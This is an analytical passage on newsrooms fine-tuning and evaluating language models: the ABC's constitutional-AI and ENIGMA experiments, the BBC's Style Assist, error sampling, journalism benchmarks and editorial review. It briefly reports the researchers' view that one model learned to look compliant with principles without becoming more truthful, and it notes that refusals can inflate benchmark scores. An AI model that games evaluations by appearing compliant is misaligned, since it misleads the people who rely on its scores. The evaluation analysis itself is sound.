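This is a shortened form of constitutional AI. GPT-4-turbo revised the answers according to written principles, but it didn't criticise them first, and no judge compared the two versions. The revised answer counted as better only because GPT-4-turbo had been instructed to follow the principles. If it introduced a mistake while revising, the training would have taught the small model to prefer the mistake.

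The choice of principles is a bigger problem. The ABC's AI Principles are seven commitments about how the organisation will use AI, and most of them can't guide the wording of an answer. In the one on accuracy, the ABC promises that staff will be accountable for any content it creates using AI. In others, it promises to respect creators' rights and to keep experimenting as the technology changes. GPT-4-turbo presumably relied on the ordinary meaning of headings such as "Accuracy" and "Mitigating Bias". If so, the prompt might have worked about as well with the headings alone.

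The ABC didn't publish the pairs, so outsiders can't check what the rewriting did. The perplexity of the answers, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, gives some indirect evidence. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely next pieces of text. Before any fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 9.37 on the preferred answers and 10.04 on the rejected ones. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 9.10 and 10.54.

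So both models already leaned slightly towards the preferred answers. Seneque and colleagues suggest that the models' original training may have already had some of the effect intended for the principles. The lean could also simply reflect the odd wording of answers deliberately written to break a list of principles.

The researchers also measured how much information the questions and answers shared with the articles, and found little (0.142 on a normalised scale). They wanted little overlap because they were trying to extract patterns of reasoning. They state that they made the examples to improve the model's abilities, not to meet editorial standards. The experiment therefore tests reasoning exercises based on news, and shows very little about what a model learns from the news itself.

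### Training with ORPO

For the preference pairs, the researchers used odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024. Unlike direct preference optimisation, ORPO doesn't need a saved copy of the model, which saves memory. It combines imitation of the preferred answer with a penalty for favouring the rejected one:

$$L = -\log p_w + \lambda \log\left(1 + \frac{1}{R}\right), \qquad R = \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}$$

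Here *p*₍w₎ and *p*₍l₎ are the probabilities the model gives to the preferred and rejected answers. For each answer, ORPO takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, because the probability of the whole answer would be tiny. *R* is the odds ratio, and the constant *λ* sets the weight of the penalty.

If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.6 and the rejected one 0.4, their odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The penalty, before *λ* scales it, is log(1 + 1/2.25), or about 0.37. If the two answers were equally likely, the penalty would be log 2, or about 0.69.

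The imitation term deals with a weakness of direct preference optimisation, whose loss can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the probabilities dropped to 0.3 and 0.16, the odds ratio would still be 2.25 and the penalty 0.37. But the imitation term, −log *p*₍w₎, would rise from 0.51 to 1.20, so training would counteract the drop.

Many newsrooms could afford to repeat this training, which needed only modest hardware. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B with QLoRA, the memory-saving form of LoRA, on single graphics processors with 24 gigabytes of memory. Ten passes through the pairs took about 2.4 hours with SFT and about 3.8 hours with ORPO.

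### Two benchmarks as stand-ins for editorial principles

The researchers had no test for the ABC's standards, so they matched two of the principles to public benchmarks. They used TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, as a proxy for accuracy. In the version they used for the small models, each question comes with several true and false answers, and the score is the share of probability the model assigns to the true ones. The benchmark does not measure staff accountability, which the ABC's accuracy principle also covers.

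The experiments used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) as a proxy for the principle on mitigating bias. Many of its questions invite a stereotyped answer. For example, a model might read that a 22-year-old and a 70-year-old applied for the same job, then have to answer which of them was bad with computers. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Other versions of a question supply the missing fact, to detect models that refuse to answer even when they have the evidence.

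The researchers used a shorter version of BBQ that covers age, nationality, race, gender, sexual orientation and physical appearance. They acknowledge that its categories come from American employment law. An Australian broadcaster would also want to know how a model writes about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. BBQ fits the wording of the ABC's principle, which is about discrimination, but a model could score well on it and still favour one political party.

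TruthfulQA doesn't give the model a document to report accurately, so a model could improve its score without becoming less likely to leave out an attribution such as "the senator said" or to invent a figure for job losses. BBQ is a little closer to newsroom work because the model has to stay within what a passage supports, but the passages are very short and the answer choices are fixed.

The researchers also tested the models on the harder part of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, to check that any improvement on the other two tests didn't come with worse general reasoning.

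### Results beside the controls

Seneque and colleagues compared their data with 897 random examples from each of three general datasets. The controls for SFT were LIMA's data and OpenOrca, a collection of questions answered by OpenAI's models. The control for ORPO was UltraFeedback, a set of preference pairs, in a version that corrects an earlier overlap with TruthfulQA. The table gives the percentage change from each model's score before fine-tuning.

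| Training data | Llama, ARC | Llama, BBQ | Llama, TruthfulQA | Mistral, ARC | Mistral, BBQ | Mistral, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA (SFT) | +2.78 | −1.75 | +4.56 | −0.42 | −2.17 | +13.69 |
| OpenOrca (SFT) | +0.59 | +16.34 | +22.57 | −0.85 | +12.81 | +11.01 |
| ABC (SFT) | +7.17 | +7.20 | +18.26 | +3.25 | +14.57 | +22.64 |
| UltraFeedback (ORPO) | +2.78 | +7.64 | +21.75 | −0.85 | +5.26 | +12.25 |
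| ABC (ORPO) | +6.44 | +7.48 | +23.51 | +2.68 | +5.26 | +17.97 |

These are relative changes, not percentage points. A model that went from 40% to 49.4% on TruthfulQA would have gained 23.5%.

The main result is Llama-3-8B's 23.51% gain on TruthfulQA, but most of that gain didn't depend on the ABC's data. Training on UltraFeedback, which contains nothing from the ABC, produced a gain of 21.75%. If the original model scored 45%, the difference between the two gains would be about 0.8 of a percentage point, or six or seven of the 817 questions. UltraFeedback did slightly better than the ABC's data on BBQ. In supervised fine-tuning with Llama, OpenOrca beat the ABC's data on both benchmarks, by a wide margin on BBQ.

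The ABC's data did better with Mistral. With SFT it beat both controls on all three tests, and with ORPO it beat UltraFeedback on two and tied on BBQ. Its most consistent result was on ARC, where it came out ahead every time. This makes sense, since GPT-4-turbo had written the examples as reasoning exercises. The ARC result reflects well on the method of making examples, but has little to do with editorial standards.

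Seneque and colleagues also compared their models with the makers' own instruction-tuned versions. Meta had used more than 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama-3-8B, about 11,000 times as many as the ABC used. The ABC's ORPO model scored 5.2% higher than Meta's version on TruthfulQA and about the same on ARC. Meta's version scored clearly higher on BBQ, and the researchers concluded that recognising social bias probably needs a larger and more varied set of examples.

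The ABC's 897 examples were less efficient than the difference in numbers suggests, because GPT-4-turbo wrote them and they carried over some of what OpenAI had already taught that model at great expense. This may still be a good trade for a newsroom, although it brings in OpenAI's principles as well as the ABC's.

### What the principles contributed

The experiment can't show whether the principles helped, because no version of it removed only the principles. UltraFeedback differs from the ABC's pairs in its questions, its answers and how its makers produced the preferences. A better control would have kept the ABC's questions and asked GPT-4-turbo for one good answer and one bad one to each, without a list of principles. If a model trained on those pairs did just as well, the principles would have added nothing.

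The closest available test of the principles is to compare the ABC's two kinds of training, because only the ORPO pairs involved the principles. With Mistral, the ORPO model gained less than the SFT model on all three tests, including BBQ, where it gained 5.26% against 14.57%. With Llama, ORPO did better on TruthfulQA (23.51% against 18.26%), barely better on BBQ and worse on ARC. Seneque and colleagues conclude that it is important to add more sources of data at the preference stage, but the extra material came with a smaller gain in four of the six comparisons. The two kinds of training also used different losses and settings, so these figures don't show whether the principles helped or did harm.

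The way the researchers chose the final models is another reason to distrust small differences. During training, they saved several versions of each model and chose among them by their scores on selected benchmarks. If those included the benchmarks in the table, the final scores are too high. Suppose ten saved versions are equally good, but their measured scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest-scoring one will be about 1.5 points too high on average, which is more than the likely gap between the ABC's data and UltraFeedback on TruthfulQA. Choosing versions this way is normal, but the final score should then come from questions that were not used to make the choice.

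The researchers say they didn't try every setting or model, or refine their prompts. They say they aimed to show that an organisation can combine published methods with its own data, and they did show that. They also planned to write tests specific to the ABC and to collect many more preferences from editorial staff using the internal tool. The tests would have been the more important addition, because without them nobody could tell whether better scores meant better journalism.

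### The same principles in a prompt

Seneque and colleagues also tried putting the principles in a prompt, without training the model. They compared three sets of instructions for GPT-4-turbo with a plain one that told the model it was a helpful assistant. One set contained the AI Principles, another added a sample question and answer, and the third came from the internal tool.

The instructions improved the BBQ score by up to 78.58%. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 77.54% for a prompt with the principles, while its results summary gives 26% for the version with the added example. If all three figures are right, the example made the prompt much less effective, and the tool's own prompt did about as well as the principles. That would suggest that the model needed careful instructions of some kind, but not these principles in particular.

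The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. OpenAI didn't give the researchers the probabilities needed for the usual multiple-choice scoring, so GPT-4-turbo wrote out its answers and a program identified each one in the text. Some of the improvement may have come from answers that were easier for the program to read. Reminding a model to avoid bias could also make it choose "the passage doesn't say" more often, which is right for many BBQ questions. In a newsroom, the same habit could make it omit a fact that the source clearly states.

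On TruthfulQA, the custom prompts lowered the scores by up to 5.55%. These scores measure how closely the wording of an answer matches reference answers, so a model could lose points by adding a caveat to a correct answer. The fall therefore isn't good evidence that the principles made GPT-4-turbo less truthful, but the results also don't show that they made it more truthful, as a newsroom would hope from a principle called "Accuracy".

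The researchers warn that these scores can't be compared with those of the fine-tuned models. They didn't compare training Llama or Mistral with putting the principles in the models' prompts, so it's unclear whether the training was worth the effort.

### A second method with real editorial policies

In *ENIGMA*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) tried a more ambitious approach, using nine principles from the ABC's Editorial Policies. These are about journalism and suit the purpose much better than the AI Principles. One requires reasonable efforts to ensure that material facts are accurate and in context. Others require due impartiality and a diversity of perspectives, and forbid misrepresenting any perspective.

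The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with only a billion weights, again using LoRA and a processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. They trained it on 20,000 general reasoning questions, each with one of the nine principles in the prompt. They avoided editorial text so that the model couldn't appear to follow a principle just by repeating words shared by the principle and the answer.

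The training has three parts. The main one is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes four answers to each question and learns to prefer those that score above the group's average. An answer scores one point if it puts its reasoning and its conclusion between the right markers, and zero otherwise. Whether the conclusion is correct doesn't affect the score. Once all four answers use the markers properly, their scores tie and the model learns nothing more from this reward.

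The second part breaks such ties by rewarding answers that seem to reflect their principle. Suppose the model wrote an answer with the impartiality principle in its prompt. The program calculates how probable the same answer would be under that principle and under two others from the list. If *s*₀ is the score under the right principle and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scores under the others, the strength of the link is

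$$I = \log 3 + \log\frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

The scores are average log-probabilities per piece of text. *I* is zero if the answer is equally probable under all three principles, and it can be at most log 3, or about 1.10. A related term in the loss works in the other direction, rewarding the model when a prompt and its principle can be matched to the right answer.

The third part is a penalty for moving the model's internal representations too far from those of the original model. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical measure of how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. The penalty is meant to stop the model from developing strange behaviour as it is trained to increase the other rewards.

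None of this requires people to compare answers or supply correct ones, so it would be cheap for a newsroom to run. But an answer can be linked to a principle without complying with it. A model could make its answers recognisable by using a phrase typical of the impartiality principle, even if the answers were not impartial.

### Testing a constitution before training

Seneque and colleagues also proposed the Sufficiency Index, a way to judge a constitution in advance. They paired the nine positive principles with nine negative ones and measured how well a model could tell the two kinds apart. The index combines this measurement with how much the positive principles help the model predict correct answers.

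The experiments tested two sets of generated negative principles. The first set mostly reversed the positive principles, for example by telling the model to yield editorial control to outside interests. The second described bad practice more concretely, such as summarising third-party reports without reading the original documents, or letting sponsors approve changes to copy about themselves. With the second set, the index for Gemma 3 1B rose from 0.715 to 1.959. The positive principles hadn't changed, so the entire increase came from rewording the negative ones.

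Another part of the index measured how often a positive principle made the correct answer easier to predict than a negative one did. If the content of the principles made no difference, this would happen about half the time. For Gemma 3 1B, it happened 7% of the time with the first set and 27% with the second. So telling the model to publish uncorroborated claims usually helped it predict the right answer more than telling it to get the facts right. The researchers attribute this partly to how they worded the prompts. The results suggest that the model was responding to something other than the principles' meaning, perhaps their length or vocabulary.

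The paper's concrete negative principles may be its most useful part for a newsroom. *ABC Align* asked GPT-4-turbo to break promises about an organisation's use of AI. An instruction to rewrite a story and "[s]elect quotes that support a predetermined angle" would be much easier to follow, and would produce rejected answers that resemble mistakes journalists make.

### ENIGMA's results

The researchers tested the models on TruthfulQA and on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. They ran two versions of their method, one for each set of negative principles. They also ran two controls with GRPO alone, one that used only the reward for correct markers and one that broke ties with random noise.

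| Model | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma 3 1B | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| GRPO, markers only | 14.1% | 36.1% |
| GRPO, markers and noise | 18.3% | 33.9% |
| ENIGMA, concrete negatives | 20.5% | 50.2% |
| ENIGMA, simple negatives | 23.7% | 24.0% |

The version with concrete negatives improved on both tests, with a large gain of 12 percentage points on TruthfulQA. But the scoring makes it hard to know what improved. An answer counts as correct if its wording is closer to the true reference answers than to the false ones, and "I have no comment" is an acceptable answer. In one example from the paper, the models were asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The original model wrongly predicted mild discomfort, while the trained model replied that it had no comment and was marked correct. When the researchers didn't ask for its reasoning, the trained model correctly answered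 that the seeds are generally harmless.

A model that declined to comment on every question would score extremely well on this test but be useless to a reporter. The paper doesn't report how many of the trained model's answers were refusals, so the gain could reflect better knowledge, more caution or both. A newsroom might welcome some extra caution, but not on questions the model can answer.

Every model in the table scored below 25% on GPQA, which is about what random guessing would get on its four-choice questions. The original model must often have failed to give an answer that the grading program could read. Training it to put its conclusion between markers could therefore raise the score without making it better at science. The control with random noise supports this suspicion, because it gained 4.7 percentage points, about two-thirds as much as the version with concrete negatives.

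Seneque and colleagues argue that the principles explain the difference between their two versions, since the one with the higher Sufficiency Index became more truthful and the other became much less so. Two runs are very little evidence for such a rule. It is also unclear how the negative principles could have had this effect. According to the paper's description of the training, each prompt contained a positive principle, and the program drew the alternatives from the positive list too. Both versions used the same nine positive principles. If the negative ones played no part in the training, the two runs had the same inputs, and the gap of 26 percentage points on TruthfulQA would be due to chance. Seneque and colleagues mention that results varied between runs, but not by how much.

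Measured directly, the link between answers and principles was weak in both versions. The version with concrete negatives scored 0.094 out of a possible 1.10, equivalent to giving the right principle a probability of about 37%, when guessing among three would give 33%. The version with simple negatives scored slightly higher, at 0.102, although it did far worse on TruthfulQA. The researchers attribute this to the model learning to look compliant without becoming more truthful. If they are right, a newsroom couldn't use this measure to check whether a model follows its standards.

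The second experiment fixes one clear fault of the first by using principles about journalism. It also compares all its variants after the same 2,000 training steps, so the researchers didn't choose a different stopping point for each. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because the GRPO controls also had them in their prompts. A useful control would have replaced them with nine irrelevant rules and changed nothing else. The second paper doesn't report the ABC's own editorial tests promised in the first. It again uses TruthfulQA as a proxy for truthfulness but scores it differently, so the two papers' results on it can't be compared.

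The researchers acknowledge that they used one model, one training set and one list of human-written principles. They expect the method to work on much larger models but haven't tried it on any.

### What the broadcaster went on to use

The ABC's retrieval tool has had much more practical use than either training method. *ABC Align* used reviewed answers from an internal tool, apparently ABC Assist, which the paper's acknowledgements mention. Damian Cronan, the ABC's chief digital and information officer, gave a talk about ABC Assist in September 2025, according to IBC, which runs a broadcasting trade show. By then, 600 to 700 of the ABC's roughly 5,000 staff were using it. The tool searches decades of radio, television and online material, and can take a reporter to the exact frame of an old interview. An LLM writes the answers, and the ABC wanted it to respond like another journalist, in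 line with the ABC's editorial standards.

In the system Cronan described, the ABC's archive is in a searchable database and an LLM provides the interface, although Cronan also said the ABC now had "a model that I can't buy", containing everything it had ever produced. Cronan said the ABC tries to buy what the market offers and to spend its engineers' time on what it can't buy. Access to its own archive fits that policy better than a fine-tuned model does.

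In 2026 the ABC chose a general model, Anthropic's Claude, as its main AI platform, starting with a pilot for 100 employees, according to ABU's *ABC Expands AI Adoption with New Editorial Safeguards* (2026). The ABC was also testing AI tools that turn regional radio bulletins into online articles, which staff review before publication. Cyber Daily's *ABC's Anthropic partnership will see AI generate articles* (2026) gives no error rate for that trial. An anonymous staff member who took part said that the articles had needed only minor changes, such as putting numbers into digits and shortening some passages, and had contained no factual errors so far. This is one person's impression of an unfinished trial, but it concerns articles that the ABC might publish, which neither of the training experiments tested.

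## Testing the model and running it under editors

The Australian Broadcasting Corporation tested fine-tuned models but gave its journalists a retrieval tool instead. The BBC has gone further and redrafts local stories for publication with a model it fine-tuned itself.

### The BBC's model and Style Assist

The model predates the tool. Danijela Horak, head of AI research at BBC Research & Development, said in *Move over, Black Mirror* (Flatt, 2024) that by April 2024 a team there had been fine-tuning an open-weight LLM on the BBC's own data for "a very long time". The team gave the model harder tasks as it learned the BBC's tone and ways of working. A year later, in *Q&A with Peter Archer* (Borchardt, 2025), Archer, who runs the BBC's generative AI programme, said the model reflects the BBC's style and standards, and called the approach constitutional AI.

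By November 2025 the BBC was describing three kinds of training: instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses), "constitutional alignment" with written principles, and preference learning from better and worse answers. As with the ABC's experiments, a good result from the finished model wouldn't show whether the principles had helped.

Style Assist rewrites stories from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, which the BBC funds and local news organisations staff. According to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025), a finished report enters the BBC's content system, the model puts it into house style, and a senior journalist checks it for accuracy and clarity before publication. Newsrooms in Wales and the east of England tried Style Assist first. On the same day, the BBC announced a second tool, At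 a Glance, which uses a single approved prompt to add bullet-point summaries to long articles.

The BBC's internal guidance in early 2025 was that generative AI should not directly create news, but Archer saw value in using it for summaries and reformatting. The distinction makes sense because a reporter has already established the facts in a story that only needs rewording. But rewording can still change a fact, for example when "could" becomes "will".

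According to BBC figures from November 2025, about 150 local democracy reporters were producing more than 250 stories a day, and a BBC journalist took about half an hour to adapt each one. Adapting them all would have taken about 125 hours of work a day. *Balancing Automation and Accuracy* (Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) reports that Style Assist cuts the rewriting to under five minutes, though this figure comes from a study of public documents, not from independent timing. If the five minutes include the senior journalist's check, a 20-sentence story gets about 15 seconds a sentence.

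*As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) still counted Style Assist among the BBC's main AI tools, though the documents it examined ran only to the end of 2025. The BBC aimed to publish more of the local stories with the same staff. Each extra story is useful to readers but also another chance to publish an error, so the error rate before review matters more as the tool helps the BBC publish more stories.

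### Checking a draft claim by claim

The BBC's account from November 2025 also mentions a check of 2,400 generated sentences to see whether the source supported them. Sentences are easy to count, but one sentence can contain several claims. Suppose a local report states that "council officers estimate that higher parking charges could raise £300,000 over two years", and the model writes, "Higher parking charges will raise £150,000 a year." The draft presents an estimate as a certainty and omits that it came from council officers. It also splits the total evenly between the years, which the report doesn't do. Counting faulty sentences would record only one failure here, instead of the two or more found by counting claims.

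The first step is to split each draft into claims. A checker then marks each one as supported by the source, contradicted by it or absent from it. A model can do the splitting and suggest the matching passages, but people should make the final judgement on the test set. Two people should mark some of the same stories separately. If they often disagree about what counts as support, the error rate depends on who did the checking.

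Each error also needs a grade for severity, separate from its type. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* records both for the sentences it marks, and a newsroom can do the same. Dropping "officers estimate" from a story about parking is the same type of error as dropping "police allege" from a story about a named suspect, but the first is fairly minor and the second could be libellous. A newsroom might accept a few minor errors per hundred stories and refuse to launch after a single serious one, provided it sets the rule before it sees the results.

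Quotations are easier to check because a program can compare each one with the source, character by character, and flag any that differ. A person still has to confirm that each quotation is attributed to the right speaker and hasn't been cut in a way that changes its meaning.

Checking each claim in the draft against the source can't find omissions, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. The checker also has to list the essential facts in the source before reading the draft, then look for them in it. In the parking story, those might be the result of a vote and an objection from local shopkeepers.

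Omissions may be among the more common faults. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, asked an editor at the Norwegian daily Bergens Tidende what goes wrong when AI writes short versions of its stories. The editor said the problems are clumsy grammar or a summary that misses what the reporter considers the main point, and "almost never hallucinations".

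Checking a story's claims doesn't catch every failure. According to News Machines, VGX, an experimental product from the Norwegian newspaper VG, presented a story about a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news and produced another in a mixture of Norwegian and Swedish. Every claim in both stories could have been correct. VGX also included its internal reasoning in a published summary and identified the Swedish king as Norway's head of state. A claim check would catch the error about the king, but an editor has to read the whole story as a reader would to catch the others.

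Journalists also make mistakes when they rewrite copy, so the blind comparison with a general model given the same instructions should include human rewrites of the same stories as a baseline for error rates. The test should also measure how long editors take to make each version publishable, because a draft with fewer errors can still take longer to fix if its errors are harder to find.

The stories also need to be more recent than the training data, which is easy for the BBC because the reporting service supplies new ones every day.

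### What 2,400 sentences can establish

Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the checkers found no unsupported sentence among the 2,400. The true error rate could still be above zero, because a model that seldom makes mistakes will sometimes produce a clean sample by luck. If each sentence has the same independent probability *p* of being unsupported, the probability of a clean sample is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 2,400 times. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest rate the sample leaves open at 95% confidence:

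$$(1-p)^{2400} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/2400} \approx 0.00125$$

This is 0.125%, or one sentence in 800. At 250 stories a day with 20 sentences each, the model would write 5,000 sentences, so it could be making about six errors a day before review. Six is a ceiling, not an estimate. The ceiling rises quickly once the checkers find anything:

| Unsupported sentences found in 2,400 | Highest rate at 95% confidence | Errors a day in 5,000 sentences |
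|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125% | 6 |
| 1 | 0.20% | 10 |
| 6 | 0.49% | 25 |

To show that the model makes fewer than one error a day, the checkers would have to read about 15,000 sentences in a row, or three days' output, without finding an error.

All of this assumes that sentences are independent, but sentences from the same story aren't. If the model mistakes a council's refusal of a housing scheme for approval, the headline, the opening and a later sentence about when building starts will all be wrong. A short, simple report, on the other hand, may produce 20 error-free sentences with little risk of a mistake. Twenty sentences from one story therefore provide less information than twenty from different stories.

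Statisticians adjust for this with a correlation *ρ*, which measures how alike the sentences in a story are in being right or wrong. With *m* sentences from each story, a sample of *n* sentences is worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If the 2,400 sentences came from 120 stories and *ρ* were only 0.1, they would be worth about 830. A clean sample would then allow a rate of up to 0.36%, or 18 errors a day.

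The newsroom can avoid guessing *ρ* by counting stories instead. If it checks 120 stories and finds none faulty, up to about 2.5% of stories could still be faulty, or six out of 250. Each of those six may contain several errors. Gemini's faulty answers about the TikTok ban averaged four errors each, and at that rate six faulty stories would contain about 25.

Taking two sentences from each of 1,200 stories would give a much better estimate of the sentence error rate. But it would take far longer, because the checkers would have to read 1,200 source reports. They also couldn't look for omissions in stories they hadn't read in full. For a tool like Style Assist, it seems better to check whole stories and accept a wider margin of error.

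Checkers also miss errors. If they notice only 80% of unsupported sentences and find none in a sample of 2,400 independent sentences, the true rate could still be as high as 0.156%, instead of 0.125%. A newsroom can measure the share its checkers catch by planting known errors in some of the test drafts and counting how many they find.

The sample also has to resemble the work the model will do. Results from Wales and the east of England may not hold for a region whose councils publish different kinds of documents. A random sample may contain hardly any election or court stories, where a mistake does the most harm, so it makes sense to sample those separately.

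Comparing two models takes more stories than many newsrooms would expect. Suppose 10% of a general model's stories contain an error, compared with 5% of the customised model's. With separate random samples, the newsroom would need about 430 stories from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 120 from each, it would usually miss the difference.

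### Tests made for journalism

Checking hundreds of stories by hand is expensive, so a ready-made benchmark would help. *NewsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early one for Chinese. Ten journalism students wrote its 1,267 test items under a senior journalist's supervision. The items cover five tasks: writing headlines, summarising, continuing a text, expanding it and refining its style. Some of the instructions are written to lead the model into breaking a rule, for example on privacy, discrimination or journalistic ethics.

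GPT-4 graded the 817 short answers, and the researchers found that its grades correlated well with human ones. But its grades for writing barely separated the eleven models, which all scored between 2.18 and 2.44 on a scale from 0.75 to 2.5. On multiple-choice questions about writing, the best model, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, got 53% right and the worst got 24%. So either the writing tasks were easy or GPT-4 graded them generously. GPT-4 also came first in three of the four overall measures, including both of those it graded. These models are obsolete, but many newsrooms will want to use a model as their grader and will face the same problem.

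Nishal and colleagues proposed a general framework for evaluating AI in journalism in the same year. Some of them then tried to design tests with the journalists who would use them. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) held a day-long workshop with 23 practitioners from American newsrooms, universities and companies. A survey beforehand helped them choose six uses of AI, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and timeliness. For each value, small groups discussed how an AI system might violate it and how to build a test case that would detect the violation.

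This approach produces a testing method rather than a score. The researchers turned it into a prototype "cookbook" for one use, extracting information from documents, and newsrooms can adapt the cookbook to their own material. Newsrooms have to do more work than they would with NewsBench, but editors who write their own test cases know what it means when a model passes them.

*Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025) introduces NewsAgent, a benchmark of more than 6,000 articles that tests a task closer to reporting than to rewriting. The model starts with incomplete first-hand material and a fixed release date, and has to search for background, choose evidence and revise its draft. The paper reports that similarity to the human-written article was not a reliable sign of quality. This matters for customised models because one trained on a publisher's archive should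 be especially good at resembling its articles.

BonEval, the Swedish benchmark that Borggren and colleagues built for Bonnier News, depends heavily on such similarity in its three writing tasks, but it is still more informative than a general benchmark. Their 8-billion-weight model averaged 46.0 on BonEval, compared with 41.6 for the model they started from. On EuroEval, an existing set of Swedish tests, the average fell from 58.7 to 57.2. A publisher that looked only at EuroEval would have concluded that the training made the model slightly worse.

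The BonEval average also hides a drop from 30.0 to 24.0 in the model's score for picking out the people, organisations and places central to an article. A publisher that wanted the model to tag its archive would care about that score rather than the headlines. BonEval's summary test had only 100 examples, all from one publication, so small differences there mean little.

A public benchmark helps rule out weak models with little effort. It can't replace the claim check, because a model that writes excellent Swedish headlines may still drop "officers estimate" from a report about an English council.

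### Review before publication

Human review is supposed to catch the remaining errors, and how well it works depends partly on who does it. At Bergens Tidende, the reporter who wrote a story checks the AI's short version, then an editor does. About one in ten of the AI versions needs a fix. The editor Trattner interviewed estimated that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes.

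These are one editor's estimates, and the newspaper is a partner in Trattner's research centre and helps to fund it, as Trattner discloses. The explanation is still convincing, because a reporter who has just finished a story knows what it should contain, while anyone else must first work that out from the original. An employee of Schibsted, the group that owns Bergens Tidende and VG, told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common" in AI-generated content in general. The narrower task may produce fewer errors, or the reporters may be quicker to spot them.

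Checking a redraft takes more work with Style Assist, because the local democracy reporter who sat through the council meeting works for another organisation and the senior BBC journalist who approves the redraft wasn't there. The reporter is best placed to notice a wrong emphasis, but sending the redraft back for a quick look might delay the story.

At VG, which publishes about 200 articles a day, one AI model proposes headlines and search terms, and a second model does a first check before the suggestions reach a journalist. In October 2026 the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the newsrooms that use the system. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been fine and some of the accepted ones wrong, so a person would have to check a sample of both to measure accuracy.

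Review can take so long that the tool isn't worth having. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call the time spent on review the "verification tax". Review can also become so quick that it checks very little. Reuters requires its journalists to verify AI-generated claims before publication, yet it can publish some financial alerts in six to eight seconds. That may be long enough to compare one figure with a press release. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi point out that Reuters also has traders among its readers, who notice a wrong number almost at once. A council story has no such readers, so an error in it may go unnoticed for months.

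Editors find the extra checking tiring. For the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August 2026, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries. Nearly all the newsrooms treated human oversight as their main safeguard. A former responsible AI lead at the Finnish broadcaster Yle worried that the work was falling on middle managers who already had too much to do. At the Indian news site Scroll, staff went over AI-assisted copy with a "fine-tooth comb", more closely than they would have checked other copy, and became so fatigued that Scroll limited how much of it they have to review.

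An accurate model makes reviewing duller, which can make errors harder to catch. At the sampling example's ceiling of six errors a day, if ten journalists reviewed 25 stories each, each would read about 500 sentences a day and encounter fewer than one error on average. If they caught four out of five errors, the newsroom would still publish more than one a day. Sharma cites three studies by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 participants, in which people adopted deliberately wrong AI answers and became more confident. The participants weren't editors checking copy, but the result is a reason not to assume that reviewers catch nearly everything.

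European law may encourage superficial human reviews. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is in charge of responsible AI at Czech Television, questioned how the exemption would work in practice, telling Sharma that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets".

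Planted errors would help here too, as long as the newsroom uses them in practice sessions and not in the live queue, where one might get published. The newsroom could measure what share of the errors editors catch and whether that share falls late in a shift, then use the results to set a limit like Scroll's.

### Logs, corrections and retesting

An editor reading one story at a time can't see a pattern that only appears across thousands. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's responsible AI team, gave the Reuters Institute the example of a translation tool that uses male pronouns more than female ones, which becomes obvious only across something like 10,000 texts. The same applies to a model that drops "officers estimate" slightly too often. Kasper Lindskow, head of AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, wants people to review the output as a whole as well as each item.

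To make this possible, a newsroom has to log every draft together with the source text, the exact version of the model and its instructions, the published story and the name of whoever approved it. The difference between the draft and the published story is the most valuable part, because it shows what editors had to fix, and each fix can become a test case. It doesn't show what they missed, so somebody should run the full claim check on a random sample of published stories every month.

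Scroll is trying a more detailed approach called the "News Atom", which labels each sentence of journalism with its provenance and attribution. Sannuta Raghu, Scroll's head of AI product, developed it. A human or automated checker could use the labels to trace a sentence in a draft directly to the person who made the claim. However, the labels take work to create, and a wrong one would mislead the checker.

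Corrections are a poor measure of accuracy because they depend on somebody noticing the error. An interviewee told Columbia Journalism Review that errors sometimes came up at a Cleveland newsroom's AI rewrite desk but that none had been published. That may be true, but the newsroom only knows about the errors it found. When it finds one, it can use the log to search for other stories in which the same version of the model made the same mistake. If it corrected only the story that drew the complaint, the other errors would stay online.

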